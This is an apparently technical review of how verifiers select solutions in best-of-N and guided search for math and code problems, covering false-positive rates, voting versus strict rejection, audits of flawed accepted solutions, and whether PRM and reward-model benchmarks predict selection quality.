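Dorner and colleagues show formally that best-of-N accuracy up to some number of samples doesn't determine accuracy with more samples. If a verifier's accuracy levels off below 100%, another verifier could match its results up to that number, to within any chosen margin, and still approach 100% as samples are added, while a third could match them and fall towards 0%. The fall is impossible if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right, because then more samples can't reduce accuracy.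 The small verifier of Cobbe and colleagues got worse beyond about 400 solutions, so its curve must have been non-concave on at least some problems.

Dorner and colleagues prompted Qwen and Llama models to score answers from 0 to 10, mostly averaging five scores per answer. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers performed almost identically up to three samples and then diverged. Over the full GSM8K test set, a 4-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter verifier also did equally well in small searches and differed only in larger ones. The formulas closely matched the measured accuracies on individual questions, but the team estimated each ROC curve from the same 1,000 responses that it used to simulate the search. The match therefore confirms that the algebra is right, but it doesn't show that a curve estimated from one batch of responses would predict the results on another.

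Choosing the top-scored solution can also work better than picking at random among accepted solutions, though the benefit evidently depends on the kind of problem. On MATH-500, a subset of 500 MATH problems, Iyengar found that choosing the solution scored highest by Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers, gave a right answer 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for language-model judges that accept or reject. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method gave a right answer about 43% of the time, less than the 46% to 49% from a single judge's verdict.

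### Asking more judges

Checking each solution several times and going with the majority works well against false positives if the checks make independent mistakes. But a flawed solution that gets past one judge often gets past others. For instance, ten judges that only compare final answers will all approve the flawed solution to the 3-by-6 garden problem.

Iyengar models this by giving each solution its own acceptance chance *q*, the probability that a single check accepts it. A majority vote over repeated checks pushes these chances towards 0 or 1. With enough checks, it accepts every solution whose *q* is above one half and rejects every one below. It therefore accepts correct solutions with a *q* of 0.6 more often than a single check would, but also flawed solutions with a *q* of 0.75. Repeated checks lower the ceiling exactly when they multiply the false-positive rate by a larger factor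 than the true-positive rate.

An example shows both outcomes. Suppose 40% of solutions are correct. Among the flawed ones, 60% are deceptive, with a 75% chance of passing any one check, and the rest have a 5% chance. A single check therefore accepts 47% of flawed solutions, and a majority of very many checks accepts 60%. In one version, checks always accept 90% of the correct solutions and never accept the others, so voting gains nothing there and the ceiling drops. In the other version, every correct solution has a 60% chance of passing each check. Voting then raises the true-positive rate from 60% to 100%, which more than makes up for the extra false positives. The last column uses the same assumptions to calculate what happens if a solution has to pass three checks out of three:

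| How correct solutions fare | Ceiling, one check | Ceiling, majority of very many checks | Ceiling, three out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% always pass, 10% never do | 56% | 50% | 70% |
| Each passes 60% of the time | 46% | 53% | 36% |

A majority vote helps when judges are inconsistent about correct solutions, while requiring every check to pass helps when they are consistent about correct solutions but inconsistent about flawed ones.

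Real judges share many of their mistakes. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A judge picked at random accepted a wrong answer about half the time, so if the judges had erred independently, only about 15% of wrong answers would have been accepted by six or more.

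On these MATH-500 answers, taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of a single call raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and the share of correct ones accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%. The false-positive rate grew by the larger factor (1.052 against 1.026), so by the rule above the extra calls should lower the ceiling. They lowered it on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling barely moved (71.8% before, 71.7% after) and success changed by at most 0.3 points, so the extra calls were more wasteful than harmful. On GPQA, the extra calls helped. They cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the average ceiling from 56.9% to 63.8%, and a search over 64 solutions gained 4.8 points.

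### Rejecting on a single objection

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the strict rule in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. Under this rule, a verifier rejects a proof if any of several checks reports an error. They reason that a single check will probably miss a real error because such errors are hard to spot, whereas a capable model seldom makes a convincing case against a sound proof. If only one check finds the error, a majority vote overrules it.

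Three versions of the proof check were tested. The simplest has a model read the whole proof several times. Another splits the proof into short passages and has the model examine each one. The "progressive" version combines the two by checking the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, stopping as soon as a check finds an error. Three rounds take at most seven checks.

In a preliminary comparison on IMO-GradingBench, a collection of human-graded solutions to olympiad-level proof problems, majority voting made almost no difference, while the simple strict rule kept improving as the number of checks grew. The team then used GPT-5-mini to verify all 1,000 solutions, counting only those with full marks as correct. (The false-positive rate for a single check, and both ratios, are calculations from the published scores.)

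| | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | *t*/*f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check of the whole proof | 91.7% | about 34% | 2.7 |
| Progressive, up to seven checks | 85.0% | 18.4% | 4.6 |

The false-positive rate fell by almost half, and the true-positive rate fell by about 7 points. If these rates held on a problem with a 20% solve rate, the ceiling would rise from about 40% to 54%. At a 2% solve rate, it would rise from 5% to just under 9%, so strict checking improves the search but does not make it trustworthy.

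The gain is probably limited because the checks miss some of the same errors. If a second reading had been independent of the first, two checks would have reduced the false-positive rate from 34% to about 11%, but using up to seven reduced it only to 18%. This comparison is rough because most of the seven checks focus on only part of the proof. But flawed proofs that pass every check a model can make will survive this rule no matter how often it is applied, and a larger search will produce more of them.

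The method may reject fewer correct proofs than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues read samples of the rejected proofs that human graders had marked correct. In 10 of 20 cases from GPT-5-mini, the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed, and in another 6 it had found a minor one. For Gemini 3 Pro, 8 of 10 rejections were justified. The small model Qwen3-30B-A3B raised baseless objections in 18 of 20 cases, so the method suits only models that rarely invent errors. The samples are small, and the researchers were reviewing their own method, but the results also cast doubt on the human graders' labels.

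The team also used the rule in a loop where Gemini 3 Pro wrote a proof, checked it and revised it until it passed. On the six problems of the 2025 IMO, the model scored 13 of 42 points without the loop, 17 with up to twelve readings of the whole proof, and 22 with progressive checking. Progressive checking used about a quarter fewer tokens than the repeated readings, but more than seven times as many as writing the proofs without checking. The test covered only six problems, and the loop revises proofs as well as choosing among them. No run used just one check per round, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from the strict rule and how much from the chance to revise.

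## How often are the solutions that a search selects flawed?

Few researchers have checked the solutions that a search selected. In two recent studies of mathematics, the flawed share ranged from 8% to 49%, but the studies differ in their problems, selection methods and judges. Stroebl and colleagues ran many more tests on programs that had passed a few unit tests. Wang and colleagues had people read solutions that a search had selected and that reached the right answer. Rao and colleagues had people read solutions that matched the known answer, some of them after several failed attempts. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) audited the proofs that their olympiad system had accepted.

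| | What the search selected | Who judged it | What counted as a false positive | Flawed share of selected solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroebl and colleagues | programs that passed basic tests | a fuller set of tests | a wrong program | rises with attempts |
| Wang and colleagues | the solution a reward model preferred, out of up to 256 | human annotators | a right answer with flawed reasoning | above zero at every N, higher on harder problems |
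| Rao and colleagues | solutions that matched the known answer, within 8 attempts | three people with doctorates in mathematics | a right answer with flawed reasoning | 28% to 49% |
| Moshkov and colleagues | proofs that passed 16 judgments out of 16 | three language models | a proof that earned less than full marks | 2 of 25 (8%) |

All of these shares are false discovery rates.

### Late successes are flawed more often

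The earliest of these studies used code, where a longer list of tests can replace a human judge. Stroebl and colleagues had each model write at least 200 programs for every HumanEval task and 50 for every task in MBPP, another set of short programming exercises.

One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. One program turned decimals into whole numbers but still passed the basic tests, because those tests contained only whole numbers. Other accepted programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. Some of the empty-list failures are debatable, since the tasks don't always specify how to handle that case.

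The share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rose with the number of attempts, as expected when the remaining tasks are the hard ones. The rise was steep for Llama-3.1-70B and much gentler for the Code Llama and Command models, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive explanation for this. They also traced much of the difference between weak and strong models to a subset of tasks with poor tests, so a search over tasks with better tests might show a much smaller effect.

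Rao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in mathematics because they worried about training data, where a solution that matches the known answer by luck can teach a model bad reasoning.

They had Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions to each problem and sorted the problems by when the first match appeared. In one group, exactly one of the first two solutions matched. In the next, the first two failed and a match came at the third or fourth attempt, and in the last group it came between the fifth and the eighth. The mathematicians read 100 randomly chosen matching solutions from each group without knowing which group a solution came from. Two language models judged separate samples of 1,000 per group:

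| Judge | 2 attempts: judged flawed (%) | 3–4 attempts (%) | 5–8 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28.0 | 35.0 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8 | 18.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7 | 9.5 | 12.6 |

With only 100 solutions in each group, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is very unlikely to be. Only one mathematician read each solution, so the data can't show how often two would have agreed.

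Even the 28% figure leaves out easy problems. A problem needed at least one failure and one success to enter a group, so the groups exclude every problem that the model got right on both of its first two attempts. Including those would presumably lower the flawed share.

One of the two model judges rejected about half as many solutions as the mathematicians did, and the other about a quarter as many, although both were told to fail any solution that didn't convince them. Some of the solutions they rejected may have been sound, in which case they missed even more of the flawed ones. Still, the share that each judge rejected roughly doubled from the first group to the last, much as it did for the mathematicians. Model judges like these could therefore show how the share of flawed solutions changes while badly underestimating how large it is.

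Another of their experiments shows how bad an accepted solution can be. One problem defines *a* as the whole-number part of √2 and *b* as the decimal part, and asks for *a* and 1/*b*. The reference answer, √2 + 1 (about 2.414), covers only 1/*b*. In one of 16 attempts, Llama begins sensibly, drifts into strings of unrelated words and then gives 2.414 as its answer. The check could not detect the gibberish, or that both the solution's final answer and the reference omitted *a*.

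### How fast should the flawed share rise?

Rao and colleagues also derived how the flawed share should depend on the number of attempts, and their measurements allow a rough test of that theory. They assume that sound solutions always match the known answer and that unsound ones match it with some fixed probability ε. If the first match comes at attempt N, the observed pass rate is 1/N. Taking that rate at face value, their formulas reduce to

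flawed share = (N − 1) × ε / (1 − ε), up to a maximum of 100%

To get the measured 28% at two attempts, ε has to be about 0.22. The formula then predicts 56% at three attempts, 84% at four and 100% from five onwards, a far steeper rise than the one measured.

One success in four attempts is weak evidence that the true pass rate is a quarter, however. A more careful version of the theory treats every solve rate as equally likely in advance and averages over the rates that could have produced the observed result. That average simplifies to

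flawed share = N*ε* / (1 + N*ε*)

With ε at about 0.19, this also gives 28% at two attempts, but only 37% at three, 44% at four and 49% to 61% at five to eight. The mathematicians' 35% and 49% are close to the lower end of these ranges, which is reasonable agreement given the small samples.

The measured shares may be underestimates because ε isn't fixed. An unsound solution can easily reach the right answer when there are only a few plausible answers, but is less likely to when the answer is a long expression. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that real verifiers vary in this way and say they held ε constant for simplicity.

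They also tested what happens when the check itself is wrong. They replaced 20% of the known answers in the training data with "0", so that nearly any solution matching one of these answers had to be incorrect. These are false positives in the other sense, since the check accepts a wrong result. Llama-3.1-8B matched the false answer 4.3% of the time with two attempts per problem and 28.1% of the time with 16. If attempts were independent, the 4.3% rate for two would imply a rate of about 30% for 16, so the increase is about what more attempts alone would produce, without each attempt getting any worse.

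### A persistent gap is not a growing one

Of these researchers, only Wang and colleagues had people check the solutions selected by best-of-N, weighted voting and tree search. They used Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters and drew up to 256 solutions per problem. They took 100 problems from MATH, 100 from Omni-MATH and 90 from AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A 72-billion-parameter ORM scored the solutions for best-of-N and weighted voting, and a 7-billion-parameter PRM guided the tree searches. Weighted voting selects an answer, so the team graded the highest-scoring solution with that answer.

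The team calculated automatic accuracy, which counts every selected solution with the right final answer, and manual accuracy, which counts only those whose reasoning the annotators also approved. Both generally rose with N for every method, but manual accuracy was lower at every N.

That result may not conflict with the rising rates in the other two studies, because the gap is measured differently. It is the difference in percentage points between automatic and manual accuracy, whereas a false discovery rate is the share of accepted solutions that are flawed. If automatic accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and manual accuracy from 30% to 50%, the gap remains 10 points, but the flawed share of solutions with right answers falls from 25% to 17%. The gap would have to widen to 15 points to keep that share at 25%.

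Rao and colleagues also separate late successes from early ones, while accuracy at a given N combines them. Suppose that, of every 100 problems with an accepted solution, 60 needed two attempts, 25 needed three or four, and 15 needed five to eight. At the measured rates for these groups, about 33% of the solutions accepted within eight attempts would be flawed. That is only 5 points higher than in the first group alone, even though nearly half of the latest successes are flawed. Annotators could easily miss such a small increase in a sample of 100 problems.

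The selection rules also differ. An answer check treats all solutions with a matching answer alike, whereas an ORM can rank a well-argued solution above a lucky guess. A persistent gap is consistent with the theory of best-of-N, which allows accuracy to rise, level off or fall as N grows, depending on which solutions get the highest scores. But the result does show that, at least for these models, a larger search would not eliminate the flawed solutions.

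### What the human readers counted as errors

The annotators looked for missing steps, faulty logic, wrong calculations and misunderstood concepts. Wang and colleagues give an example of each, some more serious than others.

Llama-3.1-70B had to compare sums over pairs of subsets in an AIME problem. It wrote seven steps with headings such as "Derive a formula", but derived no formula and calculated nothing. It then gave the correct answer, 245. A blind guess would have had a one in a thousand chance of being correct, so the model may well have memorized the published answer.

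In another problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had to find the second number in a continued fraction for the cube root of 2. It set up the right expression but calculated its value as 3.318 instead of about 3.847. The answer is just the whole-number part, which is 3 either way. In a third, the same model had to find the last digit of a tower of 24 powers of 24. It misread the definition and used a tower of only four, but both towers end in 6.

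The instructions let annotators overlook minor errors that didn't affect the final answer. Annotators could have excused the mistake in the cube root under that rule, yet the team presents it as a typical false positive. Other annotators might reasonably have disagreed about which errors were minor, so the absolute rates are less certain than comparisons between models or problem sets that the same people graded.

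At N = 256, the share of Qwen2.5-Math-72B's right answers that had flawed solutions rose with the difficulty of the problem set, as in ProcessBench. On AIME, this share was higher for Llama-3.1-70B than for a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the larger model's missing steps and logical errors. Training for mathematics seems to have mattered more here than size, though each rate comes from at most 90 selected solutions.

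The flawed share was also much higher for pass@N than for best-of-N. Pass@N counts a problem as solved if any of the N solutions has the right answer, which is a lenient test on AIME. A program that guessed whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would find the right answer within 256 attempts on about 23% of problems. Best-of-N would count that answer only if the verifier ranked it first.

Researchers often treat the difference between pass@N and best-of-N as the improvement that a better verifier could bring. When annotators also checked the reasoning, this difference shrank considerably. Many of the problems that best-of-N seemed to miss had no sound solution for a better verifier to select, or too few to find easily.

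The team also tried to automate the checking by asking GPT-4o and two large open models to identify the flawed solutions among 453 labelled ones from searches with N = 256. None did well enough to replace the annotators, which is consistent with the low counts from Rao and colleagues' model judges. All of these judges are now old. Wang and colleagues also didn't test generators that write long chains of reasoning before answering, so their rates may not hold for current models.

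### How guided search loses its correct solutions

A search can also return a flawed solution because it discarded all the sound ones along the way. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured this loss in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* by comparing beam search with plain repeated sampling, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and MATH problems. They used two kinds of verifier, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd and a value model, which estimates the chance that an unfinished solution will reach the right answer.

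They measured coverage, which is another name for pass@N, not a false-positive rate in either sense. But coverage limits every later choice, because if all the finished solutions are wrong, the search will submit a wrong one however good the final selection is.

Guided search started well ahead. With one finished solution per problem, the PRM raised coverage on GSM8K by over 20 points compared with unguided sampling. By 16 solutions the advantage had gone, and at 32 guided search was about 5 points behind. The losses were larger on MATH, as these results for DeepSeekMath show:

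| Coverage of guided search minus repeated sampling (points) | MATH level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) | Level 5, absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 solution | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Value model, 32 solutions | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| PRM, 1 solution | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| PRM, 32 solutions | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

The comparison even gives guided search an advantage, because it compares the methods at equal numbers of finished solutions. For each solution it kept, the beam search generated eight candidates at every step and discarded seven. Repeated sampling therefore had higher coverage despite generating far less text.

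Beam search loses correct solutions because it keeps only a few candidates at each step, and wrong ones can fill every place if enough of them share a mistake that the verifier scores highly. In the fence problem, suppose 64 candidates have reached step 2 and the search keeps eight. Four candidates correctly calculate the perimeter, but ten calculate the area instead and get higher scores. The search then keeps eight candidates that give 24 metres of fence and discards all four correct ones, which it can't recover at a later step.

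This risk recurs at every step. If a solution has ten steps and the verifier has a 5% chance of discarding every good candidate at each one, the search keeps a good candidate to the end only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). That is much better than a single attempt by a generator that is right 20% of the time, but five independent attempts by that generator have a 67% chance of including a right answer. Unlike a failed attempt in repeated sampling, one bad ranking in beam search can ruin all the other attempts. A wider beam lowers the risk at each step, but Yu and colleagues still found a considerable loss at the first step when keeping 16 candidates, the widest beam they examined there.

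To confirm the cause, the researchers completed each unfinished solution several times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. They then classified each failed search as a generation error or a selection error. Between 77% and 89% were selection errors, meaning that the generator had produced valid candidates at every step or had stopped producing them only because of the verifier's choices. Selection errors were most common where few candidates were valid. Generating more candidates at the first step produced valid ones on more problems, but the verifiers hardly improved at choosing one and sometimes got worse.

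A valid candidate can still contain an error, such as the one in the area step of the 3-by-6 garden problem. The study therefore shows how often search loses the right answer but doesn't measure whether the surviving solutions are well reasoned.

Yu and colleagues tried a simple remedy whose success suggests that the value model's rankings were unreliable. Instead of keeping the highest-scoring candidates, they drew candidates at random, with higher scores improving the odds. In the most random version, a candidate with a score of 1 was only about 10% more likely to be drawn than one with a score of 0. This version still preserved a valid candidate more often than the ranking did, by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 points on problems from difficulty levels missing from the value model's training. The top-ranked candidates may have been too similar to one another, so that keeping several of them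 gave little protection against a shared mistake.

The verifiers were small, and the researchers suspect that noisy labels in Math-Shepherd weakened the PRM. They didn't test whether larger verifiers would avoid the problem. Wang and colleagues' tree searches mostly kept improving up to N = 256. This may be partly because one of their methods divides the candidates into separate branches and selects within each, so a flawed candidate selected in one branch can't displace correct ones in the others.

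### When one acceptance ends the search

The olympiad system of Moshkov and colleagues is much more recent, and its verification is far stricter. The system scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra write proofs: the general release, a version fine-tuned on examples of proofs and reviews, and a version trained by reinforcement learning. The last two also act as verifiers, and each judges every proof eight times. The system accepts a proof only if it gets full marks in all 16 judgments. Otherwise, the system revises the most promising proofs and tries again, for up to eight rounds.

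To test this rule, the team ran the system on 30 development problems and audited 300 of the resulting proofs. The audit covered all 25 proofs that the panel had accepted and 275 that it hadn't, chosen to cover a range of verifier scores. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 graded each proof from 0 to 7, and the lowest grade counted. If the grades differed by more than two points, the three models read one another's assessments and graded again.

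Twenty-three of the 25 accepted proofs got 7 points. One got 6 because of a small formal slip. The other got 0 because it relied on a symmetry that doesn't hold, and a counterexample refuted its result. The false discovery rate is 8%, or 4% if the proof with the formal slip counts as correct.

The published rates imply that the jury considered 123 of the 300 proofs correct and 177 incorrect, which makes it possible to work out what each alternative rule would have accepted:

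| Rule | Correct proofs accepted (of 123) | Incorrect proofs accepted (of 177) | Incorrect among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release, 8 of 8 judgments | 95 | 56 | 37% |
| Reinforcement-learning version, 8 of 8 | 44 | 22 | 33% |
| Fine-tuned version, 8 of 8 | 38 | 8 | 17% |
| Last two together, 16 of 16 (the rule used) | 23 | 2 | 8% |
| Last two together, 14 of 16 | 50 | 30 | 38% |
| All three versions, 24 of 24 | 21 | 2 | 9% |

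The rule in use has a false-positive rate of only 1.1% (2 of 177), but 8% of the proofs it accepts are wrong because it also accepts few correct ones. The shares in the last column apply only to this sample, which the team deliberately filled with difficult, high-scoring proofs. For the rule in use, however, the audit covers every proof it accepted.

Using two different verifiers was important because the fine-tuned version alone accepted eight incorrect proofs, and the reinforcement-learning version rejected six of them. The general release was too lenient to help, and adding its judgments removed two correct proofs and no incorrect ones. The two remaining incorrect proofs received full marks in all 24 judgments, so a stricter vote among these models would not have rejected them.

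The rule rejected 81% of the correct proofs, but the system could tolerate this because it had hundreds of proofs per problem. Accepting a flawed proof is more harmful because it can end the search with nothing correct to submit. When the panel accepts a proof, the version that wrote it stops, and the others only finish the current round. A final stage then ranks the finalists but can't write a new proof.

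A false rejection wastes time, but the rejected proof usually keeps its high average score, so the system can revise it in the next round or submit it at the end if the panel accepts nothing better. On the 30 development problems, the panel accepted a proof for 25, and those proofs earned 167 of 175 points. For the other five, the system submitted its highest-ranked rejected proofs, which earned 21 of 35 points from the jury. If the requirement had been lowered to 14 of 16 judgments, the panel would have accepted 27 more correct proofs in the audit, but also 28 more incorrect ones.

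The main doubt about the 8% is that language models also did the final grading, so the true share is higher if the jury misses the same errors as the panel. The competition's official graders provide a small human check. They gave full marks to the four proofs that had ended their searches, but only one point each on the remaining two problems, where both the panel and the jury had given more. The model-based estimates of the total were about 32 points, two above the official result. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that model judges share a blind spot, which is plausible, but a two-point difference across two problems is weak evidence.

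One of those problems, Problem 6, also shows the value of not accepting a flawed proof. The search was still running when the contest ended, and the team let it continue. After more than eight hours it produced a better proof, which independent mathematicians unofficially graded 4 out of 7. The extra search used about 890 GPU-hours and would not have happened if the panel had accepted the proof that earned one point.

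## Do benchmark scores predict how well a verifier selects?

Experts need many hours to read the solutions that a search selects, so researchers usually check only the final answers. They run best-of-N with several verifiers and compare the accuracy of the selected answers with the verifiers' benchmark scores. The results conflict. Accuracy and benchmark scores were uncorrelated in a comparison of seven PRMs but strongly correlated in another of 113 general reward models.

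### Seven PRMs on PRMBench

Song and colleagues had the reasoning model QwQ write eight solutions to each problem. Seven PRMs then chose among them. The accuracies below are averages over MATH and OlympiadBench:

| PRM | PRMScore | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 72.7 |
| MATHMinos-Mistral-7B | 54.2 | 73.7 |
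| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 54.2 | 73.0 |
| Llemma-PRM800K-7B | 52.0 | 72.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.0 | 74.3 |

They measured the relationship with Somers' D, a rank correlation based on pairs. A pair of PRMs agrees if the one with the higher PRMScore also selects better, and disagrees if it selects worse:

Somers' D = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (pairs with different benchmark scores)

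A value of 1 means the benchmark and the search rank the PRMs identically, and −1 means the rankings are exactly reversed. At 0, knowing which of two PRMs scores higher on the benchmark doesn't help predict which selects better. Song and colleagues report −0.05.

Seven PRMs form 21 pairs. By the rounded figures in the table, 10 pairs agree, 10 disagree and one has equal PRMScores, so D is 0. If RLHFlow had a slightly higher PRMScore than MATHMinos before rounding, the tied pair also disagrees and D becomes −1/21, or about −0.05. The published value therefore probably reflects 11 disagreeing pairs and 10 agreeing ones.

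Seven PRMs are too few to support a firm conclusion. If the two rankings were unrelated, D would still, 38% of the time, be at least 0.33 or at most −0.33. At least 18 of the 21 pairs would have to agree (a D of 0.71) for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level, so this comparison could easily miss a moderate correlation.

The best-of-8 accuracies are also close together, with a standard deviation of 0.81 points and six of the seven within 1.6 points. If two equally good PRMs choose solutions to the same 500 problems, and on 40 of them only one PRM picks a correct solution, chance alone would typically separate their scores by about 6.3 problems (√40), or 1.3 points. Much of the best-of-8 ranking could therefore be noise.

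PRMScores vary far more, with a standard deviation of 6.40, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that PRMBench distinguishes better between models. But a wide spread can have other causes. Their paper also gives a second PRMScore for Skywork-PRM-7B, 36.2, possibly because of a different cut-off. Using that score would lower D from 0 to −0.50, although the PRM would still choose the same solutions.

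Song and colleagues point out that Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B has the lowest PRMScore but selected better than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (74.3% against 73.4%). When Zhang and colleagues tested the same two PRMs on solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the Qwen PRM selected better on both MATH (88.0% against 85.4%) and OlympiadBench (47.6% against 40.4%). Both teams multiplied the step scores, so the reversal depends on the generator or on some other difference between the two experiments.

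### Better labels, slightly worse selection

What looks like stronger evidence against the benchmarks comes from the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues trained on labels from different sources. Best-of-8 accuracy here is the average over seven problem sets:

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
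| Monte Carlo, the team's own data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

In the last three rows, the ranking by F1 is the reverse of the ranking by best-of-8. But if the two scores were unrelated, this would happen by chance one time in six, and the first row doesn't fit the pattern. Across all four rows, the two scores order three pairs of rows the same way and three the opposite way.

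The gap in selection is also small and uneven. Training on the team's Monte Carlo labels gave results 1.0 point higher on average than training on human labels, but the gap was 4.8 points on Minerva Math and averaged less than 0.4 points over the other six sets. In an earlier trial, the team trained two PRMs on Monte Carlo estimates, one with yes-or-no labels and the other with the estimated probabilities. Both had an F1 of 40.2, but their best-of-8 accuracies differed by 1.1 points (65.5% and 64.4%). PRMs with the same benchmark score can therefore differ in selection by as much as those trained on human and Monte Carlo labels did.

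None of the four PRMs in the table did as well as a simple majority vote over the eight answers, which uses no verifier and was right 66.2% of the time.

The product rule can't explain the reversal, because Monte Carlo PRMs select better by their last-step score than by the product. A rule suited to each PRM would probably have widened the gap. The experiment is weak evidence that better error detection harms selection, but stronger evidence that a 16-point gain in F1 need not improve it.

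### Eleven PRMs, with two far ahead

But in a larger comparison in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues tested eleven PRMs on ProcessBench and in best-of-N. The two with the highest ProcessBench F1, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (78.3) and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (73.5), were also the two best selectors among the PRMs, with best-of-8 accuracies of 69.3% and 67.6%. The other nine had accuracies between 61.6% and 64.9%.

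The published averages are enough to calculate Somers' D for this comparison. In the main best-of-8 test, 38 pairs agree, 13 disagree and 4 have equal accuracies. Without the top two PRMs, the counts are 19, 13 and 4. The same calculation works for two further tests, one with a larger generator and one with 64 candidates per problem on a partly different group of problem sets:

| Test | Somers' D, all eleven PRMs | Somers' D, without the top two |
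|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, 7-billion-parameter generator | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Best-of-8, 72-billion-parameter generator | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Best-of-64, 7-billion-parameter generator | 0.49 | 0.22 |

The correlation is moderate in all three tests, and it falls by more than half when the top two PRMs are excluded. If the rankings of the remaining nine were unrelated, a D of at least 0.17 in either direction would occur about 60% of the time. ProcessBench scores therefore distinguished two clearly better PRMs but were little help in ranking the rest.

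The same team trained the top two models on the same filtered data, so they aren't independent cases either, and one is roughly ten times the size of most of its competitors. Better data and a larger model could well improve both error detection and selection without one causing the other. That may not matter to someone choosing a verifier, since the benchmark would still identify the right one. It matters more to someone who tunes a PRM to raise its F1 and expects selection to improve as a result.

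One ORM in the same experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, is a clear exception. The team scored it on ProcessBench by giving it each solution cut off after one step, then two, and so on. Its F1 was 38.9, about half that of the 72-billion-parameter PRM. But it selected solutions almost as well as the PRM in the main test (68.9% against 69.3%), equally well with the larger generator (70.8% against 70.7%) and slightly better with 64 candidates (60.5% against 59.2%). ORMs aren't designed to locate errors, and best-of-N selection doesn't require them to.

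Guided search does depend on judging individual steps, so F1 might predict its results better. Zhang and colleagues tried a greedy search that generated eight candidates for each step and kept the highest-scoring one. The three PRMs they tested ranked in the same order by search results as by F1. However, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's lead over Skywork-PRM-7B came entirely from MMLU STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions. On the other six problem sets, its gains and losses cancelled out, even though its F1 is 31 points higher.

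Jia and colleagues offer a more controlled comparison, because they trained six PRMs by different methods from the same Qwen model. The PRMs chose among 8, 32 or 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, from three generators:

| Training method | ProcessBench F1 | Average best-of-N accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LCA (the team's own) | 40.2 | 55.2 |
| PQM | 38.1 | 52.0 |
| ImplicitPRM | 32.5 | 49.6 |
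| OmegaPRM | 30.8 | 46.1 |
| SCAN | 29.1 | 54.2 |
| MathShepherd | 27.8 | 53.8 |

Nine pairs of PRMs are in the same order on both measures and six are in the opposite order, so D is 0.20. Without LCA, which is first on both, D is −0.20. The accuracies span nine points, so small differences between the PRMs can't be the main reason for the weak correlation here.

The generator seems to be part of the reason. PQM's F1 is 10 points above MathShepherd's. With 64 solutions from Qwen2.5-7B, PQM selected slightly better (70.4% against 69.6%), but it did worse with Llama-3.1-8B (60.4% against 65.4%) and with the much weaker Mistral-7B (28.8% against 33.2%). No single benchmark score could predict all three results, because the better verifier changes with the generator.

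### Why general reward models give a higher correlation

The strongest correlation comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that doesn't label steps. It tests general reward models, which give a response one score for its overall quality. In most of the benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, whereas earlier benchmarks such as RM-Bench (2024) used pairs of responses. The 1,865 prompts cover six areas, including mathematics, factual accuracy and safety.

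The team then had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt in seven other tests, which ranged from GSM8K and MATH to programming and general knowledge. The Pearson correlation between the models' average benchmark scores and their average best-of-16 results was 0.87, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on an upward straight line. If both sets of scores followed a normal distribution, this would correspond to a Somers' D of about 0.67, well above the 0.45 for the eleven PRMs, and the two scores would agree on the order of roughly five in six pairs of models.

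RewardBench 2 has several advantages as a predictor. Its task is a small version of best-of-N, since in most areas only the order of the scores within a prompt matters and no cut-off is needed. Averaging over seven tests removes some of the noise. A relationship is also easier to see across 113 reward models of widely varying quality than across seven PRMs with nearly equal accuracies.

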